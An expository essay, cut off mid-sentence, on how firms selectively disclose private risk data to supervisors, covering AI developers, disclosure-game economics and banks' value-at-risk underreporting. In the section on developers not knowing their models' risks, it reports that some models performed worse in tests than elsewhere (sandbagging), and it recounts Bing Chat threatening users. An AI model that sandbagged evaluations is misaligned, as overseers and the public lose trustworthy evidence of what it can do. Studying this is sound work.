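# Selective disclosure to regulators by firms that hold private risk data, from banks to AI developers

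## What supervisors see and how firms can shape it

Selective disclosure to regulators means giving them true but incomplete information about a risk, chosen to make the risk look smaller than the full record would show. Firms can do this wherever they measure the risks they create. Banks estimate how much they could lose, chemical companies study the toxicity of their compounds, aircraft makers analyse their own designs, and AI developers test whether their models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Regulators seldom have the equipment, staff or access to repeat this work, so much of what they know about a risk comes from the firm that creates it.

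Here, a supervisor is a public body that oversees a firm's risks and can demand information or changes. The term includes regulators and government safety offices.

### A plant that measures its own emissions

Suppose a company runs a plant that emits a toxic gas. An environmental agency has set a limit of 50 milligrams per cubic metre and requires a yearly report, but it has no instrument on the site. The company's monitor takes one reading a day. It reads 30 on 345 days of the year and 140 on the 20 days when workers restart the furnace after maintenance. The company reports a yearly average of 36, which is correct and well under the limit.

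The agency is the supervisor. The daily readings are private risk data, meaning evidence about the danger of a firm's product or activity that the firm holds and outsiders cannot readily reproduce. The agency cannot go back and measure last March's air. The supervisory information gap is the difference between what the firm knows, or could easily find out, about a risk and what its supervisor knows. At this plant, the gap contains the 20 bad days. If there is also a second chimney that nobody has measured, and a technician could measure it in an afternoon with a handheld sensor, the gap includes what she would find. The definition covers what a firm could easily find out because otherwise a company could close the gap by throwing away its monitor.

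Reporting only the average is selective disclosure. The firm chooses which true information to pass on so that the recipient gets a more favourable picture than the full record would give. An omission counts only if it tilts the picture this way, since every report leaves things out. An agency with several hundred plants to watch would probably prefer a summary to 365 readings from each. Writing 30 in the log on a day when the monitor showed 140 would be falsification, which is a different wrong and needs different evidence to prove.

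### Telling the public and telling the supervisor

A firm can publish what it knows or give it to a supervisor in confidence, and it may be candid with one audience but not the other. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, leans towards publication because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology and governments have limited resources. It also accepts that disclosure to a government agency or a certified auditor may suit some purposes better. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers report safety-critical information to government and to one another, and that independent experts receive key parts of it and advise both developers and government.

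The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that 16 companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, treat disclosure to the public differently from disclosure to trusted actors. Signatories promise to be open with the public, but they may hold back details that would make a risk worse, or commercial secrets whose exposure would cost them too much for what society would gain (quoted in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, 2025). They still promise to share the more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) suggests a simpler rule, under which developers would publish redacted versions of their safety documents and give the authorities the full text.

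Much of the available evidence on selective disclosure in AI concerns what companies tell the public. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 filings about AI on Form 8-K, which US companies use to announce important events to investors. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided negative news. The companies may have withheld bad news or had mostly good news to report, and nobody can tell which without seeing what they left unfiled. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave 14 large developers an average of 47% for public transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about mitigations. These scores measure only public disclosure, so a developer with a low score may still have told its supervisor a great deal.

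### Seven ways to shape the picture

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to identify four kinds of practices that firms use to impede knowledge of risk. Firms can influence what research is done and how (information generation), and control who sees the results inside and outside the firm (information visibility). They can also influence how people interpret risk evidence and whether they trust it (perceived information credibility), and avoid or limit any recognition that a risk exists (information acknowledgment).

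The table lists seven things a company could do at the invented plant and the kind of practice each most resembles. The matches are approximate.

| Way of shaping the picture | At the plant | Nearest kind in Ezell and Bucknall |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | The company never puts a monitor on the second chimney. | Generation |
| Choosing what to measure | It tests for the gas that the permit names and leaves out a more toxic by-product. | Generation |
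| Withholding a result | It keeps the readings from restart days in its own files. | Visibility |
| Summarising favourably | It reports the yearly average of 36. | Credibility |
| Making the tested product differ from the one in use | Operators burn a cleaner fuel on the day of the official test. | Generation |
| Reporting late | The bad readings reach the agency a month after it has renewed the permit. | Visibility |
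| Restricting access to staff or records | Inspectors may question the site manager but not the furnace crew. | Visibility |

None of the seven requires a firm to report a false number. Some are not strictly selective disclosure, because a company that never measures the second chimney has no result to withhold. The list includes them because they widen the same gap.

Information acknowledgment has no row of its own. It would describe managers who record a reading of 140 as an instrument fault, year after year, without asking anyone to check the instrument. Ezell and Bucknall also had auditors, insurers and users in mind for their typology, as well as regulators. Their point about visibility inside the firm matters for supervisors too. If the furnace crew's readings never reach the executive who signs the yearly report, the executive can sign in good faith, and an inspector who interviews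 only the executive will not learn about them.

Several of these practices have counterparts in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams inside developers to narrow the scope of their work, or to sign off early, to keep a release on schedule. Developers that let outside assessors see non-public information can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessors publish. People who rely on public information alone often cannot tell whether a developer softened or withheld a bad finding. An example of late reporting is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released weeks before it published information on the model's safety tests, according to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, despite an earlier promise to the White House to publish reports for significant new releases. The delay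 was in informing the public, and a government office could have received the same facts sooner. On access to staff, Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* covered an open call in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that their employers would not volunteer risk information to governments or civil society, and asked for stronger whistleblower protection.

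Casper and colleagues use the term selective disclosure more narrowly. Their example is Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. In the table's terms this is withholding, and researchers and the public lose out. Casper and colleagues do not consider what Microsoft may have told any government body. They suggest that the motive was public relations, but this is their inference.

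The seven rows leave out firms that know about a danger and deliberately avoid writing it down. Later in the same paper, Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns companies about documents discussing risks. Its example is an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault and so gives an opposing lawyer evidence. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, an American court case, as a precedent for companies losing lawsuits after discussing risks in writing. For a supervisor this is worse than an ordinary refusal, because even full power to demand records can't produce one that was never written. The guidance and the precedent show that firms have a motive to avoid recording dangers, but not how many firms act on it.

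### Hiding, not knowing and failing to act

A town downwind of the plant could suffer the same harm for different reasons. The company may be withholding bad readings. It may not know of the danger, perhaps because no instrument can yet detect the by-product. Or the agency may have had every reading and renewed the permit anyway. More disclosure would help the town if the company is hiding readings, but it would help little if the company doesn't know of the danger, and not at all if the agency already does.

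There is a serious possibility that AI developers do not know the risks of their own models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, separates gaps in scientific understanding from information asymmetries. Developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and researchers often cannot trace why a model produced a given output. Tests before release do not reliably find dangerous capabilities. In experiments, some models have performed worse in tests than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could therefore promptly share every test result with its supervisor, and both could still be wrong about the model. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that disclosures can be worth no more than what developers know, so outsiders have to do some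 of the investigation themselves. Brundage and colleagues also distinguish developers' limited understanding of their systems from their misaligned incentives, but argue that outside auditing would help with both.

Strategic ignorance falls between hiding and honest ignorance. It means not running a test because the result would have to be reported or acted on. From the outside, it looks the same as not having thought of the test. The best rough guide to telling them apart is how much effort the test would have taken. A company that skipped an afternoon's work with a handheld sensor has more to explain than one that did not spend ten years inventing a new instrument.

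Supervisors that know about a risk may still not act on it, and Bengio and colleagues offer general reasons why public institutions respond slowly. The best AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years, and some institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research. These reasons help explain inaction, but they do not show that any particular agency received a warning and ignored it. An agency may also lack the legal power to use what it learns, or even to request information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation (2026)* describes this problem for models that a developer uses only inside the company, where regulators need jurisdiction to compel disclosure of the facts that would establish it.

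Documents and their dates usually settle which of these happened. An internal memo older than the report to the agency suggests that the firm hid what it knew, and a letter in the agency's files suggests that the agency failed to act. The absence of a memo is weaker evidence of innocence than it looks, because lawyers advise firms about what not to write down. Many cases will be mixtures, in which the firm looked less hard than it could have and the agency did not press it.

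### When a firm has good reason to withhold

Some secrecy is legitimate. The most familiar reason for it is to protect trade secrets, since a developer that published its training methods in full would be giving them to its competitors. Secrecy can also protect security. A detailed account of how a company guards its models would help a thief, so Casper and colleagues, who want much more documentation than companies now provide, ask only for high-level information about security measures that does not compromise them. Publishing a finding can also help attackers directly. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to work towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that they may publish less about their safeguards to avoid helping people break them.

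These are mainly reasons against publishing. They have much less force against reporting confidentially to a supervisor, though they still have some, because each additional person who knows a secret could leak it, and an official may later take a job with a competitor. These risks are reasons to restrict who may read the information and where, and to bind readers to confidentiality, but they seldom justify leaving the supervisor with a more favorable picture than the firm has. If a weapons-related result is too dangerous to circulate in full, the developer can still tell the supervisor that the result exists and was bad.

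Firms may also fear what the supervisor will do with the information. Casper and colleagues consider the objection that reporting duties could produce evidence for stricter rules or lawsuits. They grant that this happens and can harm industry, but reply that the evidence would still have to persuade people before any such step was taken. That reply seems right for supervisors in particular, since they need the unwelcome findings more than the welcome ones to oversee risk.

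Supervisors cannot tell from a firm's silence whether its reasons for withholding information are good or bad. Bengio and colleagues note that companies limit what they disclose about training data to protect their intellectual property, competitive advantage and the security of their models, but that withholding this information can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

### What AI developers know and outsiders do not

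Bengio and colleagues list several things that a developer knows about its own model, including the training data, the results of internal tests, and any safety problems that staff ran into while building it. Much of this information remains undisclosed, and some of it is proprietary. Training data matter for safety as well as copyright, because recent research has found that filtering the data can prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological threats. Outsiders who don't know what a developer filtered out find it harder to judge how the data affect the model's safety.

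Supervisors can rarely repeat an AI developer's work. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Costs had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than their public ones, and outside researchers cannot test them without access. Since 2025, several jurisdictions have begun to require safety documents and incident reports from developers, but the rules were so new that Bengio and colleagues considered their practical usefulness uncertain.

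## Why a firm's silence does not reveal its risk

A supervisor may learn something from a firm's silence, but usually cannot infer the firm's risk from it. A firm with good readings has reason to show them, so one that shows nothing probably has bad ones. In 1981 two economists extended this reasoning and concluded that, under certain conditions, selective disclosure cannot work, because supervisors treat silence as the worst news and firms therefore disclose everything. Economists call this result unravelling. Its conditions seldom hold for private risk data, and the ways they fail explain much of the supervisory information gap.

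### How unravelling works

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed "games of persuasion", in which an interested party tries to influence a decision-maker by choosing which data to provide. His worked example was a salesman and a buyer, but he also mentioned a regulated firm and its regulator. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached the same conclusion about sellers who know the quality of their goods.

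Suppose the danger of a firm's activity, x, is equally likely to take any value from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as possible). Each firm knows its own x, can prove it at no cost, and wants the supervisor to think it is low. If no firm discloses at first, the supervisor's best guess for each one is the average, 0.5. A firm with an x of 0.2 would then do better to prove its figure, as would every other firm below 0.5.

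Once those firms have disclosed, the silent ones all lie between 0.5 and 1, and the supervisor rates them at 0.75. Firms between 0.5 and 0.75 are less risky than that rating, so they disclose too. The rating of the remaining silent firms rises to 0.875, then to about 0.94, and each round halves the distance to 1. In the end, the supervisor rates any silent firm at 1, the highest risk, so every firm below 1 discloses, and a firm at exactly 1 gains nothing by doing so.

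In this account the supervisor needs no legal power to demand data, and the firms need no public spirit. But the argument does need three other things:

- **The supervisor can trust what firms disclose.** Milgrom's salesman may conceal any piece of data or describe it as vaguely as he likes, but he cannot misreport it. Milgrom suggests that a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law might guarantee this. With private risk data, a supervisor usually has to rely on the law, in the form of penalties for false statements.
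- **Disclosure costs the firm nothing.**
- **The supervisor knows that the firm has the data.** Otherwise a silent firm may simply have nothing to report.

### When the firm may not have looked

Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) dropped the last of these assumptions. If outsiders don't know whether a firm has any information, a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no information.

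Suppose that each firm has measured its risk x with probability p. The supervisor knows p but not which firms have measured, and a firm that has not measured cannot prove it. Call the supervisor's rating of a silent firm t. A firm gains by disclosing a result below t and hiding one above it, so t is also the cut-off for disclosure.

Two groups of firms stay silent. A share 1 − p of all firms have no result, and their risks average 1/2. A share p(1 − t) have a result above t, and their risks average (1 + t)/2. If the supervisor is right about silent firms on average, t must equal the average risk across the two groups:

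t = [(1 − p)/2 + p(1 − t)(1 + t)/2] / [(1 − p) + p(1 − t)]

Clearing the fraction gives pt² − 2t + 1 = 0. One solution of this equation is greater than 1, which is impossible for a risk on this scale. The other is

t = (1 − √(1 − p))/p

When 75% of firms have measured their risk (p = 0.75), the threshold t above which they hide their results is 2/3. Half of all firms are then silent. This half consists of a quarter of all firms that have measured nothing, whose true risks average 0.5, and another quarter that are hiding bad results, which average 0.83. The supervisor rates every silent firm at 0.67, which is correct for the group but too high for the average firm that has measured nothing and too low for the average firm that is hiding something. Better statistical analysis would not help the supervisor tell the two kinds of firm apart, because neither discloses anything.

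The formula can also be written as t = 1/(1 + √(1 − p)). As p approaches 1, the square root approaches 0 and t slowly approaches 1, which is full unravelling.

| Share of firms that have measured (p) | Cut-off and rating of silence (t) | Share of all firms hiding a result | Average risk of the hiding firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 21% | 0.79 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 25% | 0.83 |
| 96% | 0.83 | 16% | 0.92 |
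| 99% | 0.91 | 9% | 0.95 |

Even when 99 firms in 100 have measured their risk, about 9 in 100 can still hide a bad result. Hiding is most common when the share of firms that have measured their risk, p, is exactly 0.75, because at lower values fewer firms have anything to hide and at higher values silence looks too suspicious.

A supervisor can avoid this problem for a particular firm by finding out whether it ran the test. If it did, p is 1 for that firm, and its silence again counts against it. In principle, a list of the tests the firm has run, without the results, would be enough, as long as the firm could not safely leave any out.

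### Are people sceptical enough?

In the discussion so far, the supervisor has drawn the right conclusion from silence, at least on average. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in a laboratory whether people do this. In their game, a sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then chose an action. The experimenters also asked the players about their beliefs, including what senders expected receivers to do.

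Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information.

Suppose that the supervisor in the example above is credulous in this way, ignoring silence and rating every silent firm at 0.5, the average for all firms. With p still at 0.75, every firm with a result above 0.5 now hides it. The share of firms hiding a result rises from 25% to 37.5%, and the true average risk of the silent firms is 0.65, so the supervisor's rating is too low even as an average for the group. If every firm had measured its risk, silent firms would average 0.75 and the error would be larger.

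Unlike the experiment's subjects, supervisors are professionals who deal with the same firms for years and can ask questions. But they may get little of the feedback that the experiment suggests people need, because they seldom learn about results that a firm has successfully withheld.

### Choosing among true results

A firm can mislead even when it discloses test results. Many risks have no single correct test, so a firm can run several and report only the best result. In one version of Milgrom's model, the interested party does this by reporting the most favourable data and withholding the rest.

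Suppose a firm runs four tests whose results are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The mean of the four will be 0.5 on average, but the lowest will average only 0.2. (The chance that all four results exceed y is (1 − y)⁴, and adding up this chance over every y from 0 to 1 gives 1/5.) With n tests the lowest result averages 1/(n + 1), so a firm that can afford nine tests can typically report a result of about 0.1. It looks safer than a firm that ran one test, although they differ only in their testing budgets.

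If the supervisor knows that the firm ran four tests and reported the lowest result, it can correct for the selection. Given a reported 0.2, the other three results must lie between 0.2 and 1 and have an expected average of 0.6, which brings the expected mean of all four back to 0.5. If the supervisor believes the firm ran only one test, it will take 0.2 at face value.

Results from tests of the same product are usually not fully independent, because the tests have something in common. The more closely the results agree, the less a firm gains by choosing among them. It gains most where methods are immature and give scattered results. This may well be true of tests of AI models for dangerous capabilities, since Bengio and colleagues found testing before release to be unreliable.

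### When disclosure has a price

Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) kept the assumption that outsiders know the firm has information but made disclosure costly, for example because competitors could use what the firm reveals. A firm then discloses only if the improvement in its rating outweighs the cost.

In the earlier example of firms with risks between 0 and 1, suppose that every firm knows its own risk and that disclosing it hurts the firm as much as a rise of c in its rating. Firms above some cut-off t stay silent, so the supervisor rates them at (1 + t)/2. A firm exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so t + c = (1 + t)/2, which gives t = 1 − 2c. If c is 0.1, the riskiest fifth of firms stay silent and the supervisor rates them at 0.9.

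In this case, the supervisor still knows that a silent firm is among the riskiest fifth, but it cannot tell a firm at 0.81 from one at 0.99. It usually faces a worse problem when it doubts whether a firm has assessed its risk at all, because a dangerous firm can then pass for an ordinary one. The cost of disclosure is also easier to reduce than this doubt, since the supervisor can keep reports confidential. Halving the cost in this example would halve the number of silent firms.

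### Strategic ignorance

Matthews and Postlewaite's *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) showed that a law requiring firms to hand over every result they have can backfire when firms also decide whether to test.

Suppose first that there is no law, testing is free, and nobody can see whether a firm has tested. If the supervisor assumes that no firm tests, it rates silent firms at 0.5. A firm can then test in secret, disclose a result below 0.5 and withhold anything higher, which lowers its rating to 0.375 on average. Since every firm has this incentive to test, the supervisor comes to expect that all of them have. A silent firm can then no longer plausibly claim that it hasn't tested, and unravelling begins.

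Now suppose the law requires firms to disclose any test results they have, and they obey. A firm that tests is then rated on the result, good or bad, so its rating will average 0.5, the same as if it had not tested. If the test costs anything, the firm is better off not running it. The law also makes a silent firm's ignorance believable, because a firm that obeys the law is silent only when it has no results.

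A firm has more reason to avoid testing when a bad result would stop the activity altogether. Suppose the supervisor permits any activity with an expected risk of 0.6 or less. An untested firm, rated at 0.5, gets its permit. A firm that tests and discloses the result has a 40% chance of losing it. Avoiding the test for this reason is the simplest form of strategic ignorance, and it breaks no reporting rule.

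Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) studied how duties to disclose affect the decision to acquire information. Polinsky and Shavell later applied the question to dangerous products and found that mandatory disclosure may lead firms to gather less information about the risks. These results concern incentives and do not show how many firms stay ignorant on purpose, but they suggest that a duty to report works poorly on its own where a firm can choose whether to investigate its risks. A supervisor may also need to require testing or reward it.

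### A bank that learns less when its supervisor looks harder

A supervisor can inspect the firm's files instead of relying on what it discloses, but Leitner and Yilmaz (2016), in *Regulating a Model*, show that this can also reduce what the firm chooses to learn. They study a bank that builds models of its own risk and a supervisor that relies on them to decide whether the bank may make an investment. The bank can build several models and choose which to show. The supervisor can find the others by monitoring the bank, and they assume that more monitoring costs the supervisor nothing extra.

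In their example, a bank has $1 in cash, some other assets, and a debt of $1. It can invest the cash in a project that pays $2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The project's chance of success and the value of the other assets depend on which of four equally likely states occurs. Amounts in the table are in dollars.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the project succeeds | 10% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
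| Value of the bank's other assets | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Expected profit of the project | −0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.60 |
| Expected loss that falls on lenders | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Expected gain to shareholders | −0.17 | +0.22 | −0.08 | +0.60 |

The interests of the bank and the supervisor diverge in state 2, where the project loses money on average. It fails 60% of the time, and lenders then recover only $0.30 of their $1, so their expected loss is $0.42. Because the shareholders do not bear that loss, they come out $0.22 ahead on average. They therefore want to invest in states 2 and 4, while the supervisor, who also counts the lenders' losses, wants investment only in state 4.

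The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the state, or a coarse one that shows only whether the world is in state 1. Without a model, the supervisor would ban the project because it loses money on average across the four states. If the supervisor sees everything, it permits investment only in state 4 when the bank has a detailed model, which is worth $0.15 to shareholders on average. When the bank has a coarse model, the supervisor permits investment in states 2, 3 and 4, because the project makes a small profit on average across those three. The coarse model is worth more to shareholders, at $0.185, so the bank builds only that one. The bank then invests in state 3 without knowing that it is in that state, an investment that neither it nor the supervisor wanted.

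Under full monitoring, the bank has no secrets because it stops gathering private information. If the supervisor agrees not to look, the bank builds both models. It shows the coarse one to get permission and privately uses the detailed one to stay out of state 3. Both the shareholders and the supervisor are better off, and the project's average profit, including the lenders' share, rises from $0.05 to $0.10.

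The supervisor can also monitor part of the time. In the general version of the model, it chooses and announces in advance a probability q of discovering all of the bank's models. A more detailed model helps shareholders avoid some bad investments, but it also exposes them to a ban on investments they would like to make. In the simplest case, the bank builds the detailed model only if q is no higher than the amount the model saves shareholders divided by the amount they could lose from a ban. In the example, the detailed model saves shareholders $0.08 in state 3 and puts $0.22 at risk in state 2, so the ratio is about 0.36. If the supervisor monitored with that probability, the bank would still build the detailed model, and the supervisor would sometimes catch it in state 2. The average profit would rise to about $0.12.

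Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring is best when the bank's private gain from information is either high or low, and that less monitoring is best only in between. When the gain is high, the bank will produce the information anyway, so the supervisor should look at everything. This happens if the bank in the example owes $0.80 instead of $1. Its shareholders then lose more from investing in state 3 and gain less in state 2, so they want the detailed model even under full monitoring. When the gain is very low, the supervisor could get the bank to produce the information only by promising to look so rarely that it would learn little.

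The result depends on two assumptions that Leitner and Yilmaz call crucial. The first is that the supervisor can commit to a level of monitoring but not to permitting an investment it knows to be bad. If it could commit to both, it could persuade the bank to produce more information even while monitoring it. The second is that the bank's models must divide risks into continuous ranges, so the bank cannot build one that groups the best and worst cases together without the middle ones. Their analysis is entirely theoretical. Empirical evidence supports their concern that banks show supervisors models that underestimate risk, but Leitner and Yilmaz do not test whether closer monitoring has made any real bank measure less.

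They suggest the framework could apply outside banking, for example to a drug company that knows more than its regulator about side effects. How far it favours leaving firms some privacy would then depend on who bears the harm. A bank's shareholders lose money when the bank misjudges a loan, so they have their own reasons to want good models. A chemical company that expects never to pay for illness downwind of its plant gains much less from measuring it. If the reasoning carries over, such a company gains so little from measuring that its supervisor does best to look at all its data and find another way to get the measurements made.

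In Leitner and Yilmaz's model, banks produce more information when more precise public models of a risk give the supervisor better information of its own. A supervisor that can already rule out the worst investments will ban them whatever the bank shows it, so the bank gains less by staying ignorant. A fine for knowingly making a bad investment discourages the investment, but it also turns the bank's own models into evidence against it. Like closer monitoring, the fine can therefore lead the bank to produce less information.

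## Banks that measure their own risk for their supervisors

Since the late 1990s, large banks have used their own models to calculate part of the capital that supervisors require them to hold as a cushion against losses. A bank that reports less risk can hold less capital. Researchers can check these reports against the trading losses and loan defaults that follow within months or years. Their results suggest that banks tend to report less risk when they are short of capital.

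### Why supervisors accept banks' own models

A bank pays for its loans and investments partly with borrowed money, including deposits, and partly with capital, which is its shareholders' money. Losses fall on the capital first. A capital requirement is the minimum capital that a supervisor makes a bank hold against its risks. Shareholders often want less capital than the supervisor does, because deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue leave other people with part of the losses.

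The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, set the first common capital requirements in 1988. Under these rules, known as Basel I, a bank sorted its assets into a few broad groups with fixed risk weights and held capital of at least 8% of the weighted total. Corporate loans had a weight of 100%, so a $100 loan needed $8 of capital whether the borrower was a stable utility or a struggling airline. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes the resulting criticism that banks had reason to pick the riskier loans within each group, which paid more interest and needed no more capital.

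To draw on what banks already knew, the Committee let them use their own models for trading risk from 1996 and, under the Basel II agreement of 2004, for loans as well. The central estimate for a loan is the borrower's probability of default within the next year. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, calculate that lowering this estimate for a typical loan from 1.5% to 0.8% cuts the risk weight from 90% to 75%. On a $100 loan, the 8% rule would require $6.00 of capital instead of $7.20.

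For trading, the usual measure was value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a set period. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at 99% confidence is $50 million, it should lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in 100, but the measure does not indicate how much more. Banks estimate it from past prices, usually over one to three years, and have to decide how volatile each asset is and how closely different assets move together. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) points out that these choices can change the estimate significantly.

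In Germany, supervisors examined a bank's loan model before approving it, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. But according to Behn and colleagues, many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, all of which needed constant recalibration. A supervisor with access to every formula might still not know whether the bank had picked the most favourable of several defensible assumptions.

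### When understating risk pays

Supervisors check value-at-risk by backtesting, which means counting the days on which a bank's trading loss exceeded its own estimate. Each such day is an exception. In the Basel II period, a bank's capital requirement for trading risk was, in essence, its average value-at-risk times a multiplier. The multiplier was 3 if the bank had four or fewer exceptions in 250 trading days, and it rose in steps to 4 at ten or more. (The requirement used value-at-risk over ten days, which banks typically obtained by multiplying the one-day figure by √10. The example below leaves out this scaling.)

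Suppose a bank's true 99% value-at-risk is 100. If it reports 100, it holds 300 in capital and expects 2.5 exceptions a year. If it reports 70, it holds only 210. When daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, the true value-at-risk is 2.33 standard deviations, so 70 is 1.63 standard deviations. Losses exceed that on 5.2% of days, or about 13 days in 250. The multiplier then rises to 4 and the requirement to 280, still 20 less than if the bank had reported the truth.

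| Reported value-at-risk | Exceptions expected in 250 days | Capital before any penalty | Capital after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 300 | 300 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 270 | 270 with four exceptions, 306 with five |
| 80 | 7.8 | 240 | 300 |
| 70 | 12.9 | 210 | 280 |
| 50 | 30.6 | 150 | 200 |

The penalty roughly cancels the benefit of a small understatement but not of a large one. Because the multiplier stops at 4, any report below 75 gives the bank a lower requirement than an accurate report would, even after the maximum penalty. The penalty also comes late. A bank that reports 70 takes about 97 trading days on average to reach its fifth exception and 193 to reach its tenth, and it has roughly a one in six chance of having fewer than ten in 250 days.

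The Committee had reason to raise the multiplier gradually, because even accurate models produce exceptions. A bank that reports its true value-at-risk has about an 11% chance of five or more exceptions in a year. Its chance of ten or more is only about 3 in 10,000, so the penalty at ten could have been much harsher without hurting many honest banks in normal times. In a crash, a harsher penalty would hurt more of them, because past prices then understate the danger and honest banks' models fail together.

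Supervisors could also withdraw permission to use the model, a power the formula leaves out. The bank would then have to use a standard formula that usually required more capital. Suppose the standard formula requires 400. A bank that reports 70 holds 210 in the first year and 280 in the second, a total of 490, while an honest bank holds 600. Losing the model in the second year would raise the underreporting bank's total by 120. It would therefore expect to hold less capital than an honest bank unless it thought withdrawal was more than about 92% likely. If withdrawal lasted three years, the bank would be deterred if it thought withdrawal was about 42% likely.

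After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Committee added a second value-at-risk calculation based on a period of severe stress. Its 2019 standard replaces value-at-risk in the capital formula with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, although supervisors still count exceptions to value-at-risk. The multiplier now runs from 1.5 to 2, the same increase of one third as before, so on its own it would still leave a large understatement profitable. But a trading desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year now automatically loses permission to use its model and must use the standard formula. The Committee also no longer lets a bank's models bring its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard methods would give. The European Union and the United Kingdom have both postponed the new trading rules. Economists are still studying how to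 make penalties for misreporting work better.

### Trading losses above the banks' own estimates

The example shows only that banks had an incentive. To see whether they acted on it, Begley and colleagues also used exceptions, the days when a bank's losses exceed its value-at-risk estimate. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk, so exceptions should still occur on only one day in 100. If they become more frequent when a bank is short of capital, its estimates have become too low for the risk it is taking, whether or not that risk has changed.

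Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly observations from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. They found that when a bank's equity-to-assets ratio fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with a sample average of 0.54. The effect was stronger at banks with larger trading businesses, after a bank's shares had done badly, and when the financial system was under stress.

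Accurate models would produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. They seem to have overstated their trading risk in calm years. This pattern fits banks understating risk when capital is scarce better than banks understating it whenever they can.

Poor models and unexpected market movements can also cause exceptions. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average, which removes lasting differences in skill between banks, and controlled for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. These controls do not rule out the possibility that some banks were unprepared for the crisis and their models failed just as losses reduced their equity.

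One test of this compares banks on either side of the point where the multiplier starts to rise. A bank with four exceptions over the past year has good reason to avoid a fifth, which would bring closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank with five already faces many of those consequences, so it loses less by understating its risk. Model quality is unlikely to change abruptly between four and five exceptions, yet banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it.

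A simpler reason for this gap is hard to rule out. Exceptions cluster when markets are volatile, so a bank that has just had its fifth may soon have more even if it reports its risk honestly. Begley and colleagues ran a separate test that allowed for earlier exceptions and still found the link with equity. They also found that reported value-at-risk responded less to recent market volatility when a bank had little equity, so banks may have lowered their figures through their volatility assumptions. However, the evidence comes from only 16 banks, and most of the exceptions occurred during one crisis.

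The capital requirement based on value-at-risk was significant but not enormous, averaging about $1.7 billion per bank in 2008, or 4.1% of core capital. Loans account for much more of most banks' business than trading does.

### Different estimates for the same borrower

Several banks often lend to the same company. Their estimates of its probability of default should be similar, because that probability does not depend on which bank makes the estimate. Plosser and Santos tested this in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018) using syndicated loans, which a group of banks makes jointly. US supervisors collect each large bank's estimate for the same loan at the same time.

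The estimates differed widely. In the 2014 version of the study, Plosser and Santos used data on 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loans, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. A Tier 1 ratio (core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets) that was one percentage point lower was associated with an estimated probability of default that was 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between low-capital and high-capital banks reached one percentage point.

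Plosser and Santos considered several innocent explanations:

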